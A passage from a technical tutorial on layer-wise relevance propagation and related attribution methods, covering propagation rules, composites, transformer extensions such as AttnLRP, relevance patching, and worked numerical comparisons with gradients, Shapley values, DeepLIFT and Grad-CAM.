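None of these scores is a mistake. The −4 means that a slight increase in $x_1$ would lower the output by four times that increase. The 1 means that $x_1$ provided half of the support that reached the output through positive contributions. Its sign is uninformative, because no score can be negative when the inputs are non-negative, β = 0 and the output is positive. Setting $x_1$ to zero would leave the output at exactly 2, so that test supports neither sign.

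A user should report the propagation rule and its parameters along with the heatmap, and shouldn't rely on the sign of a relevance score if it flips within a reasonable range of parameters. A user comparing heatmaps from several networks, such as samples from a posterior, must use the same rules for all of them. Otherwise a difference between rules could be mistaken for a difference between networks.

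### Rules for the pixel layer

The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume inputs that are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. Pixel values can be negative after the usual rescaling. They also have known limits, a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$, and the bounded-input rule, or $z^B$-rule, uses them:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \right)}\, R_j.$$

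The numerator compares the pixel with the value that would have lowered neuron $j$ the most, which is the lowest possible value for a positive weight and the highest for a negative weight. Suppose both inputs of the network in the worked example lie between 0 and 3. Inside $h_2$, the contribution of $x_1$ is still 3. The contribution of $x_2$ changes from −2 to 1, because $x_2 = 2$ lowers $h_2$ by 2, while the maximum input of 3 would lower it by 3. With the gamma rule (γ = 1) at the output neuron and the $z^B$-rule below it, the input relevances are 0.83 and 1.17.

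LRP-0 always assigns zero relevance to a black pixel with value zero. The $z^B$-rule can assign it positive relevance, which makes sense when the absence of ink matters. In Montavon's heatmaps of handwritten digits, two horizontal bars of empty background beside a "3" have positive relevance. He explains that ink there would probably have turned the digit into an "8".

The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, so it only shows which region of the image the neuron covers. Applying it to more of the lower layers makes the heatmap coarser. In a fully connected layer it would be useless, since every input would receive the same score.

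### Different rules for different layers

A composite assigns different rules to different layers. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out a strategy for this, which Montavon's tutorial applies to VGG-16:

| Part of the network | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers at the top | LRP-0 | none |
| Upper six convolutional layers | LRP-ε | ε = 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's sums |
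| Second to seventh convolutional layers | LRP-γ | γ = 0.25 |
| First convolutional layer | $z^B$ | lowest and highest possible pixel values |

According to Samek and colleagues, the top few layers compute a fairly simple function, so LRP-0 is safe there and keeps the evidence against the class. In the lower layers, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel raised or lowered the output, because many nonlinear layers lie between the two. Favoring positive contributions there spreads relevance over groups of pixels that contributed jointly.

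In 2019, this practice rested on how heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, were the first to measure its effect. Their composites use the epsilon rule or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, with or without the flat rule in the first layer. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object:

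$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}.$$

$S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. If a box covers a quarter of the image and holds half the relevance, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\mu_w$ is 2. $\mu_w$ gives more weight to small objects, which are harder to localize.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007, many of which show several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They always explained the output for the correct class, even when the network had predicted another. The comparison included Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass.

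| Method | CaffeNet, $\mu_w$ | CaffeNet, $\mu$ | VGG-16, $\mu_w$ | VGG-16, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| LRP-αβ in every layer, α = 1 | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
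| Equal relevance everywhere | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On CaffeNet, the composites clearly perform best. The alpha-beta rule used alone does badly there because it highlights every object in the picture, regardless of the class being explained. LRP-0 does better on CaffeNet than on the deeper VGG-16, where its heatmaps become erratic.

The evidence from VGG-16 is weaker. The best composite has the highest $\mu_w$, but its plain $\mu$ of 0.714 is barely above the 0.710 of Guided Backprop, and the composite with α = 1 has a lower $\mu$ than the alpha-beta rule alone. The VGG-16 results also include two $\mu_w$ values, 1.797 and 1.702, labeled as the alpha-beta rule alone with α = 2. One of them probably belongs to a composite, but even the lower value is only 0.002 below that of the composite with α = 1. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning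 its parameters, which holds for CaffeNet but not obviously for VGG-16.

The measure also assumes that the networks rely on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the correct class's logit more, so the networks rely mainly on the object. But they may also use the background, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would score lower. Randomisation tests, which replace trained weights with random ones, avoid this assumption.

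A single rule can work better than a composite for some networks. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule alone worked well for a convolutional network that classifies text. For a network that answers questions about images, using α = 1 and β = 0 throughout scored higher than a composite in tests of whether relevance fell on the right objects. Sixt and Landgraf found that the heatmap hardly changed with the answer in this kind of task, so relevance can fall on the right objects without explaining the particular answer. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest trying α = 1 and β = 0 first, because this setting leaves no parameter to choose. Transformers need additional rules for attention.

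### Merging batch normalisation

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, these layers standardise each neuron's sum using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. In the finished network, the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ are fixed, and the layer only rescales and shifts the sum, with a learned scale $a$ and shift $t$. One can therefore merge it with the linear layer before it:

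$$a\,\frac{z_j - m}{s} + t = \sum_i x_i w'_{ij} + b'_j, \qquad w'_{ij} = \frac{a}{s} w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = \frac{a}{s}(b_j - m) + t.$$

If batch normalisation comes after a ReLU, it is merged with the next linear layer instead. Samek and colleagues describe merging as the usual treatment. It is done after training, leaves every prediction unchanged, and ensures that the network contains only layers for which LRP has rules.

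However, merging can change the heatmap. Suppose a normalisation layer after the sum $3x_1 - x_2$ adds 1, and the resulting neuron has a relevance of 1. At $x = (1, 2)$ with γ = 1, handling the two layers separately gives the inputs relevances of 0.75 and −0.25, while merging them gives 1 and −0.33. The biases receive the rest in both cases. Both versions compute the same function, so anyone comparing heatmaps should also check that the software treats batch normalisation the same way.

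### Letting an algorithm choose the parameters

If heatmap quality can be measured numerically, a program can search for the rule parameters that maximise it. Zhang and colleagues use the evolution strategy CMA-ES for this search. It draws 100 candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the resulting heatmaps, moves the distribution towards the better candidates and repeats the process up to 300 times. They tuned one parameter for each trainable layer of VGG-16 on 64 ImageNet images, using either the alpha-beta rule or the epsilon rule throughout. The targets were faithfulness, sparseness (how concentrated the relevance is) and sensitivity (how much the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly).

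The tuned alpha-beta rule had a lower sensitivity than LRP-0 (0.273 compared with 1.16), a higher sparseness (0.670 compared with 0.492) and a higher faithfulness score (1.46 compared with 0.086). LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, had a still higher average faithfulness score of 2.24, although its scores varied widely. But Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, so their scores must measure something else. Tuning the epsilon rule produced the most concentrated heatmaps, with a sparseness of 0.723, but a lower faithfulness score than LRP-0.

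The experiment also lacks a comparison with a composite chosen by hand, which would be the most useful one. Zhang and colleagues did try to optimise whole composites, including the type of rule in each layer, but the search took a lot of computation and did not consistently beat tuning the parameters of a single rule. Optimising for sparseness produced heatmaps of object outlines, while optimising for faithfulness or low sensitivity produced broader regions. Tuning therefore means choosing a measure instead of a rule, which is an improvement only if the measure is sound.

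### Rules as reference flows

Gibaru and Nyiri, in their paper of November 2026, derive the rules from an optimisation problem. They treat relevance as a flow from the output to the inputs that neither gains nor loses anything at a hidden neuron. Each connection also has a reference value $\rho_{ij}$, computed from the prediction, and the flow should follow the proportions of the reference as closely as possible. If all values are non-negative, the problem is to minimise

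$$\sum_j R_j \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left( \frac{R_{i \leftarrow j}}{R_j} \,\Big\|\, \frac{\rho_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} \rho_{i'j}} \right)$$

over all flows that conserve relevance. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another and is zero if they are equal. The problem belongs to entropic optimal transport, the study of how to move a quantity from one place to another while staying close to a reference plan.

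In the only solution, every neuron divides its relevance in the proportions of the reference, and the minimum is zero. Taking $\rho_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ gives LRP-0, for which Gibaru and Nyiri extend the entropy to negative values. Keeping only the positive contributions gives the $z^+$-rule, and weighting the positive and negative ones separately gives the alpha-beta rule. The epsilon rule does not fit this formulation because it loses relevance.

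Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem does not identify a best reference or guarantee a faithful heatmap. A conserving flow with the desired proportions always exists, so the optimisation does little more than restate the rule. It makes the choice of reference explicit, but a user still needs some other reason to prefer one.

The framework is more useful for finding errors. The alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only if every neuron has both positive and negative contributions, but $h_1$ in the worked network has only positive ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, $h_1$ receives a relevance of 4 and passes on 8, because common implementations drop the empty negative term. The input relevances are then 0 and 6, which add up to three times the output of 2. Gibaru and Nyiri's corrected rule divides a neuron's whole relevance among the contributions that exist. The input relevances become −2 and 4,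 which add up to the output.

They also derive a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, by comparing the flow with the reference connection by connection instead of neuron by neuron. Suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, and these contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The $z^+$-rule uses only the last layer and sends 4 through the larger path, while the Sinkhorn rule uses both layers and sends 3.33. Multiplying the first hidden neuron by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 doesn't change the function the network computes, but the Sinkhorn rule then sends 4.29.

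Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16, using one rule at a time and treating the biases as extra inputs. They blurred patches of 200 photographs in order of relevance and scored each rule by how much more the output fell when the most relevant patches were blurred first. The $z^+$-rule and the corrected alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) both scored 0.431, the Sinkhorn rule 0.329, LRP-0 0.053 and a random heatmap about zero. The Sinkhorn rule also took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 for the $z^+$-rule. LRP-0 assigned an average of 92% of the logit to the biases, so its pixel scores accounted for very little of the output.

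On another 50 photographs, they compared the heatmaps of the two highest-scoring classes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.76 for LRP-0 and 1.00 for every other rule, so explaining the second class instead of the first left the ranking of the pixels unchanged under those other rules. Subtracting one such heatmap from the other does not help much, because the difference has the same pattern. In pictures of a cat and a dog, Kohlbrenner and colleagues likewise found that the heatmaps for the two animals looked alike with the alpha-beta rule in the upper layers but differed with LRP-0 or a small ε there.

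## Applying LRP to transformers and other modern architectures

The rules described so far are designed for neurons that multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add up the products and apply a simple non-linear function. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, also contain other kinds of operations. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) or an image into small patches, represents each token or patch by a list of numbers, and updates these lists layer by layer.

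### Where the basic rule fails

Tokens exchange information in attention heads. From each token's current numbers, a head computes a query, a key and a value. If the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these for all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key, then

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

The attention weights in $A$ determine how much of each token's value goes into the output $O$. Unlike ordinary weights, they depend on the input.

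Suppose an attention weight of 0.75 is multiplied by a value of 4, and the product, 3, has a relevance of 3. LRP-0 requires one factor to be the input and the other to be its weight, and whichever factor is the input receives all 3. A program that treats each factor as the input in turn therefore assigns a total of 6. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, prove that the epsilon rule doubles the relevance in this way for any such matrix product.

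The softmax inside the head causes a different problem because it is not a weighted sum of its inputs. If all $N$ scores are zero, it still returns $1/N$ for each, whereas LRP-0 treats inputs of zero as contributing nothing.

Layer normalisation rescales a list of numbers by the list's own mean and variance:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The inputs 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. The inputs 6 and 2 give the same outputs, as does any other pair with the larger number first. The gradient is therefore practically zero, and so is gradient times input. For lists of any length, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient times input passes on only a fraction $\epsilon / (\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the relevance. With a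 variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, that is about one millionth.

### Treating attention weights and normalisation factors as constants

Ali and colleagues run the network as usual but treat the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. An attention head then becomes a linear layer with weights $A$, to which LRP-0 applies. In the product above, the value receives a relevance of 3 and the attention weight receives 0. Layer normalisation also becomes linear. For the inputs 3 and 1, its first output is $0.5 x_1 - 0.5 x_2 = 1$, so the inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5.

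The code needs little change. As with the activation functions earlier, the programmer marks these quantities as constants and computes gradient times input.

The drawback is that queries and keys receive no relevance. If a word matters only because it directs attention to another word, its score does not include that effect.

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the relevance scores with the output for two transformers, one classifying film reviews and the other handwritten digits. The sums stayed close to the outputs, with small deviations that the researchers attribute to biases. With plain gradient times input, the sums for the digit model moved in almost the opposite direction to the outputs.

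In another test, they started from an empty text and added the most relevant tokens first, which should quickly raise the probability of the correct class. On the SST-2 film reviews, the average probability along the way was 0.847 for gradient times input. Treating only the attention weights as constants raised it to 0.855, treating only the normalisation factors as constants raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. The normalisation factors mattered more than the attention weights on all nine datasets.

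### Sending relevance through the attention weights

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al.) also assigns relevance to queries and keys. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so the attention weight of 0.75 and the value of 4 receive 1.5 each. Shapley values give the same split. If a missing factor counts as zero, the product is zero until both factors are present, so whichever factor is added second contributes the whole product. Averaging over both orders gives each factor half.

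Each number in $O$ is a sum of such products. AttnLRP first divides its relevance among the products with the epsilon rule and then halves each share. Leaving out the small stabilising constant, the relevance of an attention weight is

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\, O_{jp}}\, R(O_{jp}),$$

and a value's relevance is the same expression summed over $j$ instead of $p$.

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation at the actual scores. A score $z_i$ with softmax output $s_i$ receives

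$$R(z_i) = z_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_k R(s_k) \Big).$$

The constant term of the approximation acts as a hidden bias and keeps the rest.

An attention head with two tokens shows the difference between the two methods. Suppose its scores are 1.1 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and its values are 4 and 2. The output is $0.75 \cdot 4 + 0.25 \cdot 2 = 3.5$, and its relevance is also 3.5.

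| | Constant attention weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second value | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First score | 0 | 0.21 |
| Second score | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden bias of the softmax | 0 | 1.54 |

AttnLRP leaves 44% of the relevance in the softmax here. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is justified because a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. One way to make the softmax conserve relevance is to pass it straight through. This would give the second score a relevance of 0.25 although the score is zero, and the next step down would then divide by zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this with the language model LLaMa 2-7b on a passage about Mount Everest, the relevances reached $10^{15}$. Another way, spreading the hidden bias's share evenly over the scores, had the same result. With AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

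AttnLRP treats the denominator in layer normalisation as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from deep Taylor decomposition with zero as the root point. Sixt and Landgraf's objections apply to that theory, so the case for AttnLRP depends mainly on experiments.

### Is the extra path worth it?

One faithfulness test removes tokens in order of relevance. For LLaMa 2-7b predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93 on this test, compared with 7.85 when attention weights were treated as constant. The gap was larger for Mixtral 8x7b answering questions about a text, where the token AttnLRP rated most relevant was in the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for constant attention weights.

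Much of that gain comes from outside the attention heads. Mixtral has gates, which multiply two computed lists of numbers, and a router, which uses a softmax to weight the outputs of several sub-networks. Using AttnLRP's rules only in the attention heads raised the accuracy from 50% to 70%. Adding them in the gates raised it to 78%, and then in the router to 96%. Ali and colleagues had not proposed rules for gates or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the older method for this comparison. For Flan-T5-XL, which has neither gates nor a router, the two methods' accuracies were 94% and 91%.

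In image transformers, the rule for the linear layers matters more than the treatment of attention. On ViT-B-16, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised the faithfulness score of the older method from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19.

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the simpler treatment, which holds attention weights constant. They removed one token at a time from texts given to BERT and correlated the change in the logit with the token's relevance. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. When they removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and slightly worse on the long ones. Constant attention weights are therefore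 a reasonable first choice for token heatmaps of a standard transformer. AttnLRP has a clearer advantage in models with gates and routers, and it is necessary for explaining queries and keys.

You and colleagues also object to the equal split itself. In the product $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$. To test this on a network, they trained a small digit classifier whose attention has no softmax, so that $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ give the same result. The AttnLRP scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. A standard transformer doesn't allow this regrouping because it applies a softmax between the two products, but the example shows again that two programs for the same function can produce different heatmaps.

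### Rules for operations instead of layers

Most LRP software attaches rules to whole layers, so a new type of layer needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) attaches the rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its program, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations and follows the computation graph, the record of operations that PyTorch keeps to compute gradients.

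PyTorch's record of the computation lacks some values that LRP needs. For $c = a + b$, the gradient is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch stores neither of them, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance of $c$ between them. DynamicLRP then creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that did store its values. It recomputes $a$ and $b$ from those values, divides the relevance, and applies the steps it had postponed. The running time grows with the size of the graph at the same rate as for an ordinary backward pass.

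Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute values of its terms. As in Bach and colleagues' counterexample, a term that lowered the sum then appears to have raised it. Such sums are common in transformers because residual connections add each block's input to its output.

DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, or 99.92%. The models included the speech recogniser Whisper and Mamba, a language model without attention. Having a rule for an operation does not make the resulting heatmap faithful, however, and Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on only four models:

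| Model | Test | DynamicLRP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Top token lies in the predicted answer | 97.47% | none |
| Flan-T5-large | Top token lies in the predicted answer | 98.64% | none |
| ViT-B-16 | Faithfulness score | 1.46 | 1.46 (AttnLRP) |
| VGG-16 | Faithfulness score | 1.77 | 1.69 (the LRP library Zennit) |

The two language models find answers by scoring each token as a possible start or end of the answer. The explained score therefore belongs to a token in the predicted answer, which probably makes the first test easy. The figures fall to 93.70% and 95.06% when the correct answers in the dataset are used instead of the predicted ones. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the values, so this experiment does not test the full set of attention rules.

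On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 GB of memory rather than 0.96 GB. On VGG-16, it processed 22 images per second, compared with 29 for Zennit, and again used more memory. Its main advantage is that it can run on a new architecture without new code.

### Estimating the effect of changing a component

LRP also assigns relevance to the neurons inside a network. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic". Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a highly relevant neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one linked to sweets, the model continued a similar prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This is a single example, and strongly amplifying a neuron could change the output even if its relevance score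 were wrong.

A more systematic test is activation patching. It replaces a component's activation for one prompt with its activation for another and measures how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with an LRP coefficient $\rho$, the number by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance:

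$$\text{estimated effect} = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^\top \rho.$$

Like attribution patching, this relevance patching (RelP) needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

In the layer normalisation example, the inputs 3 and 1 have coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 for the first output. If a patch swaps the inputs to 1 and 3, the first output falls from 1 to −1. The gradient predicts no change, while RelP predicts $0.5 \cdot (-2) - 0.5 \cdot 2 = -2$, which is correct. But if the patch doubles the inputs to 6 and 2, the output stays at 1, and RelP wrongly predicts an increase of 1. Treating the standard deviation as a constant works well only for patches that leave it roughly unchanged.

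Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". Each of the 100 patches came from a sentence with the two names swapped. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching for four of the eight models, with attribution patching before the slash and RelP after it. The residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its output.

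| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across the eight models, all except the one for the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. RelP was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, and a single task with swapped names is weak evidence about other kinds of patch. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so the improvement came from the rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates. This fits Ali and colleagues' finding that normalisation matters more than attention.

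### Finding where relevance leaks

A mistake in any of these rules still produces a heatmap, which may look plausible. Adding up the relevance at every layer can reveal the mistake. At a residual connection, the sum has to include both branches, or relevance will seem to disappear.

| Change in the sum | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Doubles at a product | Both factors receive the full relevance |
| Falls almost to zero at layer normalisation | The program does not treat the denominator as a constant |
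| Changes size or sign at an activation function | The program uses the ordinary gradient |
| Changes at an attention softmax | Expected with AttnLRP, an error with constant attention weights |
| Becomes enormous below a softmax | A score near zero has received relevance |
| Changes slightly at a linear layer | Biases or the epsilon rule |

Arras and colleagues report that early implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and not to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. For example, GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has an output of −0.16 and a slope of −0.08 at an input of −1. If the relevance at its output is −0.16, the ordinary gradient gives a relevance of +0.08 at its input, whereas the correct rule passes −0.16 on unchanged.

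The easiest starting point is a version that should conserve relevance exactly, with biases and ε set to zero and attention weights treated as constants. If relevance sums to the logit at every layer, one can restore the original settings one at a time and see how much each changes the sum. The check should use full precision, because the lower-precision number formats common in language models cause rounding errors that can look like small violations of conservation.

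Scores can add up to the correct total and still be wrong, since 6, 6, 12 and 12, 6, 6 both sum to 24. The program should therefore also reproduce a case worked out by hand, such as the two-token head above. Another check is to use a ReLU network without attention or normalisation, where LRP-0 has to equal gradient times input. LXT also includes a slower version that applies the propagation rules explicitly, and the fast version can be checked against it.

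The relevance sums should be recorded separately for each network sampled from a posterior. The share of relevance that AttnLRP leaves in the softmax depends on the attention scores, so it can vary between networks and make their heatmaps differ in overall strength even if their logits are the same.

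## What other attribution methods compute on the same network

On the two-input network at $x = (1, 2)$, the relevance of $x_1$ ranges from −4 to 1 depending on the LRP rule. Most other attribution methods give $x_1$ a negative score or zero. Many of them need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of every feature. Here the baseline is $(0, 0)$ unless stated otherwise.

### Methods based on the gradient

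On the worked network, the gradient is −4 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, and gradient times input gives −4 and 6. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* calls the gradient a local attribution, because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and gradient times input a global attribution, because it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline.

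Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, the hidden neurons have the values $h_1 = 4\alpha$ and $h_2 = \alpha$. Both stay active along the line, so the gradient is constant and the scores are again −4 and 6. Averaging the gradient does change the score in the saturated example from earlier, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the feature receives $2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$, the whole output, while gradient times input gives it 0.

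SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. If the noise on each input has a standard deviation of 0.5, $h_2$ is switched off in about 26% of the copies, where the gradient is $(2, 1)$. The average is −2.42 for $x_1$ and 2.47 for $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the function. Their definition of SmoothGrad instead averages the absolute values of the gradients, which gives 3.47 and 2.47 and hides that $x_1$ lowers the output.

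### Methods that remove features

Setting features to zero requires only the network's outputs:

| Features present | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| $x_2$ only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The simplest method, often called occlusion, removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. Removing $x_1$ leaves the output at 2, so $x_1$ scores 0. Removing $x_2$ lowers the output to −4, so $x_2$ scores 6. For photographs, people usually cover a patch of pixels instead of a single pixel, and the patch size affects the result. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, the heatmap focused on the main subject only when the patches were large.

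Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. They average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features. If $x_1$ comes first, it changes the output by −4 and $x_2$ then changes it by 6. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 2 and $x_1$ then adds nothing. The averages are −2 and 4. In general,

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \Big[ f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \Big],$$

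where $x_S$ keeps the features in the set $S$ and sets the others to the baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought these values into wide use under the name SHAP and presented several earlier attribution methods as approximations to them.

### DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

DeepLIFT works backwards through the layers like LRP, but it distributes the difference between each neuron's value and its value for a reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes two rules for activation functions. One of them, the Rescale rule, multiplies by the ratio of the change in a neuron's output to the change in its input. On the worked network this ratio is 1 for both hidden neurons, and the scores are −4 and 6.

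The RevealCancel rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. In $h_2$, $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes −2. Adding the 3 raises $h_2$ by 3 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its average effect is 2. Adding the −2 has no effect if it comes first, because a ReLU cannot go below zero, and lowers $h_2$ by 2 if it comes second, so its average effect is −1. Multiplying these averages by the output weight of −2 gives −4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. Each input also receives 2 through $h_1$, for totals of −2 and 4. These match the Shapley values because $h_2$ has only one input of each sign. With more inputs, the rule is an approximation.

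Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks and explains regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer contains many channels, each a small map $A^k$ of where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map's $Z$ positions and uses these averages as weights:

$$L_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k a_k A^k_{uv} \Big), \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}.$$

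The ReLU removes evidence against the class, and Grad-CAM then enlarges the map $L$ to the size of the image. The example network has no spatial maps, but one can treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as two channels with a single position. The weights are then 1 and −2, and the result is $4 - 2 = 2$, a single score for the entire input that Grad-CAM cannot divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

### Why the scores disagree

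| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −4 | 3 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | −2.42 | 2.47 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Shapley values | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Removing one feature | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| LRP-0 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | −0.93 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
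| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The methods disagree about $x_1$ because of $h_2$. The gradient assumes that $h_2$ stays active, in which case removing $x_1$ would push $h_2$ down to −2 and raise the output from 2 to 6, hence the score of −4. In the real network, $h_2$ switches off at zero. Removing $x_1$ then lowers the output by 2 through $h_1$ and raises it by 2 through $h_2$, so the output doesn't change. Removing $x_2$ raises $h_2$ from 1 to 3, so the neuron stays active and the gradient predicts the effect correctly. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is halfway between −4 and 0 because it also counts the effect of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is absent.

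No method that gives each feature a single score could resolve this, because such scores cannot represent interactions between features. To predict the effect of every removal, the scores would have to be 0 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$, but add up to 2 for removing both. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and single-feature removal predict the effect of removing every group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

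### When LRP coincides with another method

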